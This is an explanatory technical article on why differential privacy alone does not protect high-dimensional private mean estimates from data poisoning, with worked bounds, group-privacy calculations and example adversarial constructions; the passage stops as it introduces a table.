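# Why differential privacy does not by itself protect high-dimensional mean estimates from data poisoning

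## The task: a private average of records that some contributors may have falsified

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that whatever an analyst publishes from personal data would have been almost as likely had any one person's record been different. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau now uses it when releasing statistics. Data poisoning is a separate threat, in which some contributors submit false records to shift the result. An analyst who pools data from many phones, firms or hospitals and cannot vouch for all of them faces both privacy and poisoning risks. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust and differentially private mean estimation* that methods built for one of these threats leave such a system open to the other.

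The simplest case is an average. Suppose a health service wants to publish the mean of n = 100,000 patient records, each a list of d = 400 roughly uncorrelated measurements in standard-deviation units. Nobody who reads the published figures should learn much about any one patient. The figures should also stay close to the truth if a fraction η of the records is false, say η = 0.01, or 1,000 records. Closeness is measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the 400 coordinates. The analyst sets a target error α and a failure probability β, the acceptable chance of missing that target. Averages like this are also used inside larger procedures, including gradient descent and linear regression (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*).

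### The privacy guarantee

Two datasets are neighbouring if they hold the same number of records and differ in one of them. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so one patient's record can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, ignoring δ. Pure DP has δ = 0, and approximate DP allows a small positive δ.

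δ must be far below 1/n. Kamath and Ullman (2020), in *A Primer on Private Statistics*, give the example of a procedure that prints a random δn of the records in full. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but at δ = 1/n it exposes one patient every time. For the health service, 1/n is 10⁻⁵, so δ = 10⁻⁷ is a reasonable choice.

The inequality must hold for every dataset, including those that no real population would produce. An analyst therefore cannot assume well-behaved data when arguing that an estimate is private, though they may do so when arguing that it is accurate.

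### The clipped noisy mean

The usual route to DP is to compute the quantity of interest and add random noise, and the amount of noise depends on the quantity's sensitivity. For a function f that turns a dataset into a vector, the sensitivity Δ is the largest value of ‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ over all neighbouring X and X′, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(X) plus independent normal noise in each coordinate, with standard deviation

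σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε below 1, the result satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. Liu and colleagues use this form; Kamath and Ullman use 2/δ instead of 1.25/δ, which changes the noise little.

A plain mean falls at the first hurdle. Replace one of the 100,000 records with a point a billion units away, and the mean moves by 10,000 units. Since the replacement can lie at any distance, Δ is infinite, and so is the noise. Clipping fixes this, and the whole recipe, the clipped noisy mean, has four steps:

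1. Choose a centre c and a radius R, either from outside knowledge or through a separate private computation. A radius read straight off the raw data would leak information.
2. Leave every record within distance R of c alone. Move every other record x to the boundary of the ball, at c + R(x − c)/‖x − c‖.
3. Average the clipped records. Two points in the ball are at most 2R apart, so changing one record moves this average by at most 2R/n.
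4. Add normal noise with the σ above, setting Δ = 2R/n.

Ramsay (2026), in *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation*, uses the same construction, with the same sensitivity of 2R/n, as the repeated step inside a more elaborate estimator. Ramsay's method chooses c and R by recentring the ball on each noisy mean, then privately regrowing it until it holds a chosen share of the records.

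If the health service uses R = 25, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the sensitivity is 2 × 25/100,000 = 0.0005 and σ is about 0.0057 per coordinate. Over 400 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d = 0.11. Sampling error, which exists even without privacy, is about √(d/n) = 0.06. The two are independent, so the published mean is about 0.13 from the true one. With honest data, privacy therefore roughly doubles the error. A larger sample would shrink the noise faster than the sampling error, because the noise falls as 1/n and the sampling error as 1/√n.

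### Why the radius must exceed √d

R is set as high as 25 because a record of 400 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, normally lies 20 units from the mean, even when none of its entries is unusual. A single measurement 20 standard deviations from its mean, by contrast, would be a typing error.

If a record is drawn from a d-dimensional standard normal distribution, its distance from the mean is typically about √d, and in high dimensions this distance varies very little. The squared distance is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 400, the squared distance is about 400 ± 28, and the distance is about 20 ± 0.7. Almost no records lie near the centre, although the density is highest there, because a thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^(d−1), which is very small near the centre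 compared with farther out.

A smaller ball would bias the estimate. At R = 10, practically every honest record would lie outside the ball, and clipping would halve each record's distance from c. If the true mean were one unit from c, the clipped records would average to a point roughly half a unit from c, and more data would not correct that error. A radius of 25 leaves nearly all the honest records unchanged, even if c is a few units from the true mean.

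Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that screening records by distance can catch false ones much farther out than √d, but cannot remove those at about √d without also discarding honest records.

### The adversary

The standard model of poisoning is deliberately pessimistic. An adversary reads all n honest records, which come from a distribution with mean μ, and replaces any ηn of them with arbitrary points. The analyst then has to estimate μ from the altered dataset without knowing which records are false. Diakonikolas and Kane call this the strong contamination model. In the statistician Peter Huber's older model, the adversary can only add bad records and has to choose their distribution without seeing the honest ones.

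A saboteur with 1,000 fake patient accounts could rarely read the other 99,000 files. It is still useful for a guarantee to assume one who can, because an estimator that withstands this adversary also withstands weaker ones. The guarantee also covers accidents, and Kamath lists both curators' mistakes and malice as sources of contamination.

How much damage is unavoidable depends on what the analyst can assume about the honest records. Two assumptions recur. Data are sub-Gaussian if their tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's in every direction. Formally, for some constant K, every unit vector v and every real t,

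E[exp(t⟨v, X − μ⟩)] ≤ exp(K²t²/2).

The weaker assumption is bounded covariance, which requires only that the variance in every direction stay below a limit, here 1. It allows heavy tails, in which a few honest records lie very far from the mean.

Even for normal data, some error remains however large the sample. Two normal populations whose means differ by 0.025 in one direction overlap in all but about 1 percent of their mass. An adversary who controls 1 percent of the records from either population can use them to add the part found only in the other, so that both altered datasets follow the same distribution. An analyst can't tell which population is the real one, so any estimate is off by at least half the gap, about 0.0125, in one of the two cases. The same argument for other values of η gives an unavoidable error of order η.

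Forged records can shift the mean further without being detected when the genuine data may have heavier tails. Under bounded covariance, 1 percent of genuine records may lie 10 units out in one direction. Such a cluster adds only about 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance but shifts the mean by 0.1, and an analyst who sees it cannot know whether it is genuine or forged. In general, a cluster containing a fraction η of the records can lie at a distance of order 1/√η, so the unavoidable shift is of order √η. For sub-Gaussian data, the tails must thin out so fast that the cluster can lie only as far out as order √log(1/η).

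| Honest data | Smallest possible error from corruption | Reached by known efficient methods | Size at η = 0.01, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, covariance known | η | η√log(1/η) | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| Any sub-Gaussian, covariance known | η√log(1/η) | η√log(1/η) | 0.02 |
| Covariance bounded by 1 in every direction | √η | √η | 0.1 |

These errors add to the sampling error √(d/n). The gap in the first row comes from computing time. For normal data, an error of order η is achievable with estimators such as the Tukey median, the point deepest in the data from every direction at once, but computing the Tukey median is intractable beyond small dimensions. In 2016 Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues found the first polynomial-time method with an error of order η√log(1/η), and Kamath cites evidence that no efficient method can remove the extra factor. *Statistically Optimal Robust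 Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) states that if the spread differs between directions, the sub-Gaussian and normal rates still hold when multiplied by the standard deviation in the widest direction.

The dimension d does not appear in the table. Here, an estimator is robust if the error caused by corruption depends on η and does not grow with d.

Heavy tails also complicate the choice of radius. When honest records can lie far beyond √d, clipping shortens some of them and biases the mean. Kamath bounds this bias at order √d/R at most. A larger radius reduces the bias but raises the noise proportionally. The two balance at a radius that grows roughly as √(nε), whereas for sub-Gaussian data a radius somewhat above √d is enough.

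### The tempting inference

The clipped noisy mean was built for privacy, but it also seems to defend against poisoning. In the health example, no single patient, honest or not, can move the clipped average by more than 0.0005, and the analyst adds a noise vector over two hundred times as long. Since one record has so little effect, a small minority of false records would seem to have little effect too.

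In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) noticed that the two fields pursue a similar kind of insensitivity. Under DP, they wrote, one individual's data "can never greatly affect the outcome". Statisticians had spent decades designing robust estimators, such as the median, that a few extreme values cannot shift far. In a longer draft with the same title, Dwork and Lei (2008) described robust and private analyses in almost the same words.

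Dwork and Lei took robust estimators and made them private. There is also some support for inferring robustness from privacy. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) credits Dwork and Lei with observing that private algorithms are also robust, though typically to a small number of changed records (a consequence of group privacy) and not to a constant fraction of them.

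DP limits the effect of changing one record, while a robust estimator must tolerate an adversary who changes ηn of them. DP is stricter in two other ways. It must hold for every dataset, whereas a robust estimator need only work when the honest records come from a reasonable distribution. It also constrains the whole distribution of outputs, whereas robustness requires only that the estimate be close to the truth. This extra strictness does not make up for the difference in the number of altered records.

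Fifteen years after Dwork and Lei's paper, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues still called the relationship between privacy and robustness "murky" in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2024). Liu and colleagues warn that readers might be "misled into thinking that privacy ensures robustness", and they accept the intuition behind that inference only in low dimensions.

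## Work out how many falsified records the privacy guarantee covers

The DP inequality compares two datasets that differ in one record. If an adversary replaces k records, an analyst can apply the inequality k times to compare the poisoned dataset with the honest one. This argument, called group privacy, gives a number of falsified records that an estimator can tolerate purely because it is private. At common settings the number is between 5 and 100, and collecting more data does not by itself raise it.

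### Change one record at a time

Call the honest dataset X₀ and the poisoned one X_k, and fill in the datasets between them by swapping in the false records one by one. An output is bad if it lies farther than the target error α from the true mean. Let f_j be the probability of a bad output when the estimator runs on X_j. On honest data, f₀ is at most the failure probability β. The set of bad outputs stays fixed while the data change, because the true mean belongs to the population and the adversary can only touch the records. Pure DP therefore applies to the same set at every step:

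f_j ≤ e^ε · f_(j−1), and so f_k ≤ e^(kε) · β.

With ε = 1 and β = 0.001, the bound after six changes is e⁶ × 0.001 = 0.40. After seven it is 1.10, which restricts nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The bound reaches 1 at k = ln(1/β)/ε changes, which is 6.9 here. Kamath likewise says group privacy covers about 1/ε changed points. An adversary who controls 5 percent of a million records can change 50,000 of them.

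A failure probability of 0.40 is already too high for most purposes. If the analyst can accept a failure probability of β′ after poisoning, the guarantee covers ln(β′/β)/ε falsified records, rounded down. In the same example with β′ = 0.05, this is ln(50) ≈ 3.9, so the guarantee covers three records.

The sample size n does not appear in these formulas. A larger sample raises the number of falsified records covered only if the analyst uses the extra data to make β smaller. At fixed ε and β, the guarantee covers the same small number of records in a survey ten times as large, which is a tenth as large a share of the data.

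Lowering ε raises the number of falsified records the guarantee covers, but it also adds noise. To bring all 1,000 suspect records just within the bound at β = 0.001, the health service of the previous section would have to cut ε from 0.5 to 0.0069. The noise in the clipped noisy mean grows as 1/ε, so its length would rise from 0.11 to about 8. That is far more than the error the suspect records could cause, since each can move the clipped average by at most 0.0005, and all 1,000 together by at most 0.5.

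### Add the δ terms

Under approximate DP, each step also adds δ, and every later step multiplies what the earlier steps added:

f_k ≤ e^(kε) · β + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = e^(kε) · β + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the δ term is 0.0002 at k = 6, 0.70 at k = 14 and 1.90 at k = 15. If β is 0.001, the β term passes 1 while the δ term is still negligible. If β is tiny, the δ term sets the limit, and the guarantee covers at most 14 records even for an estimator that never fails on honest data.

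Solving for k gives one formula for both kinds of DP. Write q = δ/(e^ε − 1). The number of records covered is then

k = (1/ε) · ln[(β′ + q)/(β + q)], rounded down.

The table sets β′ = 1, the point at which the guarantee runs out completely.

| ε | δ | β | Changed records covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 6 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 6 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 69 |
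| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 690 |

The row with ε = 0.5 applies to the health service. The guarantee covers 13 falsified records, but 1,000 of the service's records are suspect. If the service wants a failure probability of at most 0.05 after poisoning, the guarantee covers only 7.

k is counted in whatever unit the privacy guarantee protects. If one hostile hospital submits 50 records, k is 50 when DP holds per record and 1 when it holds per hospital.

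### How pessimistic the count is

An arbitrary private estimator may fail with only slightly more falsified records than the guarantee covers. For example, an estimator could count the records equal to some odd value, add Laplace noise (random noise with exponential tails on both sides) of scale 1/ε, and publish nonsense if the noisy count exceeds a threshold t. This check satisfies ε-DP because one record changes the count by at most one. Honest data contain no such record, so the estimator publishes nonsense with probability ½e^(−tε), which is 0.1 percent at ε = 1 and t = 6.2. An adversary who plants seven copies of the odd value raises that probability to about 77 percent.

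Nobody would build this alarm on purpose, and the clipped noisy mean does better. Changing k records moves the centre of its output by at most kΔ, where Δ is the sensitivity, and leaves the spread σ of the Gaussian noise alone. Among all output sets that have probability β before such a shift, the one whose probability rises most is a half-space facing the direction of the shift. This gives

f_k ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + kΔ/σ),

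where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the health service, Δ/σ is about 0.087. At k = 13 and β = 0.001 the bound is 0.025, where the general formula gives 0.67. It passes one half at k = 36. So a calculation for the actual mechanism roughly triples the count, and still covers less than 4 percent of the 1,000 records in question.

*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) reports a similar pattern for mechanisms that run on a random subsample of the data. For groups of two or more, its bounds for specific mechanisms are tighter than those that treat the mechanism as a black box.

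### The attacker's side of the bound

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a limit on what an attacker can achieve against a machine-learning model. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, though not the noise actually drawn, and may alter up to k training items. The attacker chooses a cost C that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. It could be the squared distance to some target model. The aim is to make the expected cost J as small as possible. If C is never negative and the learner satisfies pure DP,

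J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities, J = ∫ P[C > a] da for a from 0 to infinity. For each a, the set of models with C > a is fixed, so DP limits how much altering one item can lower the probability of that set. The integral is therefore limited by the same factor, and altering k items applies the factor k times. If the attacker wants to maximise a loss, C is never positive and the corresponding limit is J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean), so the loss can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

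An attacker who wants to cut the cost by a factor of τ must therefore alter at least (1/ε) ln τ items, rounded up. At ε = 0.1, the attacker must alter at least 7 items to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it tenfold. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3. The attacker may need to alter many more items than these minimums.

Approximate DP needs one more assumption, that C never exceeds some maximum C̄. The minimum then stays finite even for an attacker who wants a cost of exactly zero:

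k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[1 + (e^ε − 1) · J(clean)/(C̄δ)].

If ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and the cost on clean data is half the maximum, the bound allows a cost of zero once the attacker alters 14 records. Under pure DP (δ = 0), a positive cost stays above zero however many records the attacker alters.

### What the attacks achieved

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close an attacker can get to the bound. They attacked logistic and ridge regression, made private by adding noise to either the training objective or the finished model. The attack first selects k items, then changes them by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it draws a sample of the learner's noise and makes a small change to the items that would lower the attacker's loss. It then moves any item outside the permitted range back to the edge, so that a simple range check finds nothing wrong.

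They tried two ways of selecting the items. Shallow selection takes the k items with the steepest initial effect on the cost. Deep selection lets every item move, with a penalty for distance, and keeps the k that moved farthest. They also tried aiming at a noise-free copy of the learner, but deep selection aimed at the private learner itself generally worked best.

Altering 10 of 317 artificial points in the plane did little when ε = 0.1. For an attacker trying to move the model near a chosen target, the objective (lower is better for the attacker) was 3.43 with 10 altered points and 1.20 with all 317. For an attacker trying to spoil predictions, the average loss was 0.60 with 10 altered points and 1.79 with all 317. Both attacks became steadily more effective as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100.

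They also tested the attack on two real datasets. The first covered 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker tried to make ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae pass as normal, again at ε = 0.1. The attack pushed the cost below 0.69, the level at which a logistic model is undecided between the two labels. The second covered 1,598 red wines, and the attacker wanted a wine of the lowest quality to receive a top rating. At ε = 1, altering the records of 100 wines, 6.3 percent of the data, lowered the cost substantially.

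None of the attacks on these models came close to the bound. At ε = 1 and k = 100, the bound allows the cost to fall to e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of its clean value. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose, because it assumes only that the learner is private, or that their attacks may be too weak. With 100 altered points, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the attack nearer to the bound.

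An analyst should not count this gap as protection. A bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ does not establish whether an attack exists, and a better attack could close part of the gap. The models tested also had at most 11 features, so the experiments could not show how the damage grows with dimension.

Where the bound is not vacuous, it can serve as a certificate. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies it to models that many users train jointly, with DP protecting each user's whole contribution. Let F_A be the model's average confidence in its preferred label and F_B its confidence in the runner-up. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of hostile users is below

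(1/2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The factor of one half appears because the same users can both lower the favourite's confidence and raise the runner-up's. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, the certificate covers two users. Even with confidences of 1 and 0, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it covers only seven.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) applies the same idea to decision trees and reports that they can guarantee more robustness than private logistic regression. Its guarantee concerns overall accuracy, while the federated guarantee concerns single predictions.

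### Estimators that almost never fail

So far β has mostly been a moderately small number such as 0.001, but it can be exponentially small, which makes the count, ln(1/β)/ε, larger. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) based a general theorem on this in *Privacy Induces Robustness*.

Let M be an (ε, δ)-DP map from datasets to outputs. For every dataset X of n records, let G_X be a set of good outputs, and suppose that M(X) lies in G_X with probability at least 1 − β, where β may depend on n. Then, for every n, M is robust to adversarial corruption of any fraction

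η(n) = O( min( log(1/β)/(εn), log(1/δ)/(εn + log n) ) )

of its records. That is, for every X and X′ that differ in only ηn records, M(X′) lies in G_X with probability at least 1 − β^Ω(1). The O hides a constant factor, and β^Ω(1) means β raised to some fixed positive power.

The proof is the chain of single changes from earlier. Move from X to X′ through ηn steps, and let p_j be the probability that M, run on the j-th dataset, gives an output in G_X, the set that was good for the original data. Then 1 − p₀ ≤ β and

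1 − p_j ≤ e^ε · (1 − p_(j−1)) + δ.

There are ηn additions of δ, and the later steps multiply each by at most e^(εηn), so

1 − p_(ηn) ≤ e^(εηn) · (β + ηnδ).

For pure DP, setting ηn = ln(1/β)/(2ε) makes the exponential β^(−1/2), so the failure probability after corruption is at most √β, which proves the pure case. With a positive δ, the extra term is at most ηn√δ if ηn is also at most ln(1/δ)/(2ε). This bound is a power of β only if δ is about as small as a power of β, so for approximate DP it is safest to apply the theorem only to such a δ.

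Georgiev and Hopkins point out that β must be at most 2^(−Ω(n)) for the theorem to cover a constant fraction of the data. With a million records, ε = 1 and 5 percent corruption, β must be below e^(−50,000), or about 10^(−21,715). No simulation can confirm a value that small, so the bound has to come from a proof about the estimator.

Running the algorithm several times and taking the majority or median answer, the usual way to reduce a failure probability, doesn't increase the number of covered records, because every run uses up privacy. T runs multiply both ln(1/β) and ε by roughly T, so their ratio, which is the number of covered records, stays about the same.

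### Check whether log(1/β) is added or multiplied

Some private estimators reach these tiny failure probabilities with ordinary amounts of data, and an analyst can recognise them from their sample-size formulas. Suppose an estimator in d dimensions needs n = (d + L)/(αε) records, where L = ln(1/β). Doubling the data needed when L is near zero allows L to be as large as d. Then n = 2d/(αε), and the covered fraction L/(εn) is α/2, which does not depend on d. If the formula were n = dL/(αε) instead, the covered fraction would be α/d. At α = 0.1 and d = 400, the covered fraction is 5 percent under the first formula and 0.025 percent under the second.

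In the first formula, all data beyond the amount needed for the d parameters go toward lowering the failure probability. In the second, each unit of L requires d times as much data, so the failure probability never becomes small enough relative to n.

Georgiev and Hopkins compare five private estimators in this way. All estimate a sparse mean, a vector with only s nonzero coordinates. Their formulas omit logarithmic factors in d and in R, the maximum length the analyst assumes for the mean. The last column gives L divided by εn, ignoring constants and assuming L is at least as large as the term beside it.

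| Estimator | Honest data | Running time | Records needed | Fraction covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis selection | Normal | Exponential | (s + L)/(αε) + (s + L)/α² | α, if ε ≤ α |
| Subset selection | Bounded covariance | Exponential | (s + L)/(α²ε) | α² |
| Sum of squares (SoS) | Normal | Polynomial | (s² + L)/(α²ε) | α² |
| Thresholding | Normal | Polynomial | s²L/(α²ε) | α²/s² |
| Peeling | Normal | Polynomial | R · (s^1.5 · L/(αε) + s^1.5 · L/α²) | α/(R · s^1.5), if ε ≤ α |

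The estimators in the first three rows are automatically robust, and those in the last two are not. With s = 20 and α = 0.1, the privacy guarantee covers on the order of one falsified record in every 100 for the SoS estimator, and one in every 40,000 for thresholding. The first two rows are also close to the lowest error any estimator can achieve. For normal data, that error is of order η, where η is the corrupted fraction, so a fraction of α gives an error of order α. For data with bounded covariance, it is of order √η, so a fraction of α² gives an error of order α.

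Thresholding has the advantage of running in linear time and avoiding the large convex programs that the SoS estimator must solve. An estimator that does not meet the theorem's condition may still be robust for some other reason, but its privacy does not establish that.

For ordinary, non-sparse means, L is an added term for the best exponential-time estimators. Hopkins and colleagues observe that most earlier polynomial-time private estimators lacked the necessary reliability. Their own estimator, which they obtain by making a robust estimator private, is reliable enough. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) likewise notes that, for linear regression, the right sample size for privacy already implies robustness. The paper treats corruption explicitly only to simplify the exposition.

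The clipped noisy mean also has very thin tails, because its noise is Gaussian, but they do not give it a useful guarantee against poisoning. By the formula with Φ, the health service's bound for 1,000 changed records falls to one half only when β is down to about e^(−3,800). Its published mean attains that β only for a target error of about 0.6. On honest data the mean is usually within 0.13 of the truth, and 1 percent corruption adds only about 0.02 to the error of an efficient robust estimator, ignoring constants.

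### Why an ordinary δ is too large

Analysts usually choose a δ that is polynomially small in the sample size, such as 1/n², which is 10⁻¹² for a million records. At ε = 1, the δ term in the group-privacy bound exceeds 1 once 29 records are changed, which makes the bound vacuous however reliable the estimator is on honest data. For the bound to cover 50,000 changed records, δ would also have to be around e^(−50,000).

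A modified version of the faulty alarm shows that this limit is real. Its Laplace noise is truncated at ±13.7, and its threshold is set at 13.7. On honest data the alarm never goes off, so its β is zero. With one planted record it goes off with probability 10⁻⁶, which approximate DP with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ permits. With fourteen, it goes off about 64 percent of the time.

Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP for a range of δ, with ε growing slowly as δ shrinks. Georgiev and Hopkins use this in a second version of their theorem, which covers zero-concentrated DP. This definition suits Gaussian noise and bounds a different measure of distance between output distributions. A mechanism that satisfies it with parameter ρ also satisfies approximate DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) for every δ, so the analyst can choose the noise first and then pick the δ that suits the robustness calculation.

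*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how small δ must be. It studies how to estimate the frequency of each of K possible values when every person contributes a batch of m observations. A private estimator with a failure probability of order e^(−K) is robust to a fraction of order K/(nε) of corrupted people. The paper shows that the same reasoning holds under approximate DP if δ is at most ε · e^(−CK) for a large enough constant C. That δ might be practical for K = 20, but for K = 1,000 it is far below anything in common use.

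### What the theorem implies about computing time

The theorem also implies that if no efficient algorithm can be robust at some level of accuracy, then none can be private at that accuracy and fail with only a tiny probability, because such an algorithm would automatically be robust.

For the mean of normal data, this increases the required sample size only slightly. If efficient robust methods cannot improve on their error of order η√log(1/η), substituting η = L/(εn) shows that, over a wide range of settings, an efficient pure-DP estimator needs about √log(1/α) times as many records as the privacy term L/(εα) alone. Kamath and colleagues make the same substitution for their batched problem, and the result matches the sample size of their algorithm, including the square root of the logarithm.

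Other problems have larger gaps. For sparse means, about s log d records are enough if time is no object. Under a conjecture about the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, efficient robust algorithms need about s². From this, Georgiev and Hopkins derive a lower bound for efficient private algorithms of roughly

n ≥ [ (s²/α²) · (L/(αε))² ]^(1/3).

They suspect that the true requirement is the sum s²/α² + L/(αε), which would be higher.

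An example from learning theory is the parity function, which reports whether an even or odd number of certain bits is set. A known efficient private learner needs dL/(εα) examples, and an exponential-time one needs (d + L)/(εα), so L is again multiplied by d in the first and added to it in the second. An efficient learner that needed only about L/(εα) examples would tolerate a share of false labels proportional to α. Learning parities from partly false labels is NP-hard, so if such a learner existed, randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

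Some of the consequences hold even with unlimited computing time. About d records are enough to test whether normal data have identity covariance if none are corrupt, but any test needs on the order of d² records if a constant fraction may be corrupt. A private test that almost never fails is robust, so it also needs about d² records unless n is much larger than L/ε.

*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the pure-DP case of the theorem to separate efficient from inefficient estimators of the empirical mean, the average of the records collected. Without a time limit, a private estimator can come within about (d + L)/(εn) of the empirical mean. The paper's polynomial-time estimator has an additional error of about (d + L)^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)), and the paper gives evidence that no efficient method avoids this term when β is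 of order e^(−d). For the health service with L = d, the two terms are about 0.016 and 0.038, with constants and logarithms dropped. Both are below the sampling error of 0.06, so the gap matters more for estimating the average of these particular patients than for estimating the population mean.

### In low dimension, privacy and robustness match at a few records

Asi and colleagues prove that privacy and robustness are nearly equivalent for estimators of a single number. One direction follows from group privacy. If a pure-DP estimator has error α with failure probability β, it keeps the error α after ln(1/γ)/ε records are changed, with failure probability β/γ, for any γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/e, the estimator tolerates 1/ε changed records and its failure probability rises by a factor of e. For the other direction, they convert an optimal robust estimator into a private one.

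Together, these show that the smallest possible private error equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible robust error when about log(n)/ε records are corrupt. The result assumes that the quantity lies between −1 and 1, ε is much larger than log(n)/n, and the error without privacy or corruption is no smaller than some power of 1/n. Both failure probabilities are polynomially small in n, but they need not be equal.

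With a million records and ε = 1, log(n)/ε is about 14 records, or 0.0014 percent of the data. For normal data, corrupting that many records causes an error of about 0.000014, which is much smaller than the sampling error of 0.001. The equivalence therefore implies that privacy adds little error when estimating a single number, but it has little bearing on an adversary who controls 1 percent of the records.

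In d dimensions, their result weakens by a factor of roughly d. Converting a robust estimator into a private one requires the robust estimator to withstand about d/ε corrupted records, up to logarithmic factors. In the other direction, group privacy guarantees only that a private estimator with failure probability β withstands ln(1/β)/ε. The two numbers match when β is about e^(−d), the kind of failure probability that Georgiev and Hopkins require. At d = 400 and ε = 0.5, an estimator with that failure probability covers on the order of 800 records, while one with β = 0.001 is guaranteed to cover only 13.

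According to *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), if some pure-DP algorithm can learn a class of distributions, then some algorithm can also learn it when an adversary adds or deletes records, with no condition on β. Ordinary learnability does not guarantee this, because some classes can be learned from honest data but not after an adversary has deleted some of it. However, the robust algorithm may not be the private one, so this result does not show that a private estimator already in use will withstand poisoning.

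## Calculate how far colluding records can move a private mean

Group privacy accounts for how many records are falsified but not for their values. For the clipped noisy mean, an analyst can directly calculate how far those records move the estimate, because the estimator is an average plus noise that does not depend on the data.

This example has n = 1,000,000 records of d = 100 measurements, drawn from a standard normal distribution. An adversary replaces a fraction η = 0.05 of the records, or 50,000. The analyst uses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. To favour the estimator, we assume the analyst already has a clipping ball of radius R = 12 centred on the true mean. Honest records lie about 10 ± 0.7 from the centre, so clipping shortens only about 3 in 1,000 of them.

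### From one record to fifty thousand

Changing one record moves the clipped average by at most 2R/n = 0.000024. The Gaussian noise that hides this change has a standard deviation of 0.000127 per coordinate and a length of about 0.0013, roughly fifty times the largest change one record can make. Without poisoned records, the published mean is about 0.01 from the truth, because sampling error is √(d/n) = 0.01 and the privacy noise adds almost nothing to it.

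False records move the average much further when they all lie in the same direction from the mean. If 50,000 of 1,000,000 records are false and all lie 10 units out in one direction, they move the average by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If each lies 10 units out in its own random direction, their effects mostly cancel, and the average moves by only about √50,000 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.002.

For any dataset, the limit on the total movement is the number of false records times the limit for one:

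ηn · 2R/n = 2ηR,

which is 1.2 here. The sample size cancels, so more data does not lower the limit at a fixed η. The radius cannot shrink either, because it must exceed √d to leave honest records alone. The movement is therefore of order η√d. Kamath gives the same figure for the clipped mean and describes it as a weakly robust estimator.

The factor of 2 in this limit applies only if the replaced records all lay at one edge of the ball and the false ones all lie at the opposite edge. Normally distributed honest records average to the centre, so false records at one edge move the mean by ηR = 0.6. An adversary who reads the data can add another 0.10 by replacing the 5 percent of records that lie farthest in the opposite direction, for a total of 0.70.

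### Falsified records of ordinary length

Points at distance 12 would look slightly long, and 50,000 copies of one point would be easy to spot. The adversary can avoid both problems and still do most of the damage:

1. Pick a secret direction, a unit vector v.
2. For each false record, draw a fresh random unit vector u at right angles to v.
3. Submit the record 10 · (v + u)/√2.

Every such record has length 10, exactly what an honest record typically has, and no two are alike. Each has a component of 10/√2 = 7.07 along v. The components along u point in different directions and cancel. If these records replace honest ones chosen at random, the mean moves by

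0.05 × 7.07 = 0.35.

This shift is 35 times the sampling error and about 280 times the length of the privacy noise. Clipping doesn't change the false records, because their length of 10 is below the clipping threshold of 12. The adversary could raise the shift to 0.46 by deleting the honest records that lie farthest in the direction −v.

For comparison, the robust benchmark η√ln(1/η) is 0.087, with its constant factor dropped. Chen and colleagues give an efficient, non-private algorithm for normal data whose distance from the average of the uncorrupted records is at most of order

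η√log(1/η) + √(η · √((d + log(1/β))/n)).

The second term is about 0.02 here at ordinary values of β. Neither term grows with d once n is large enough, whereas the half-aligned records above shift the mean by η√(d/2).

The next table keeps η, n, ε and δ fixed, sets R = √d + 2, and varies the dimension.

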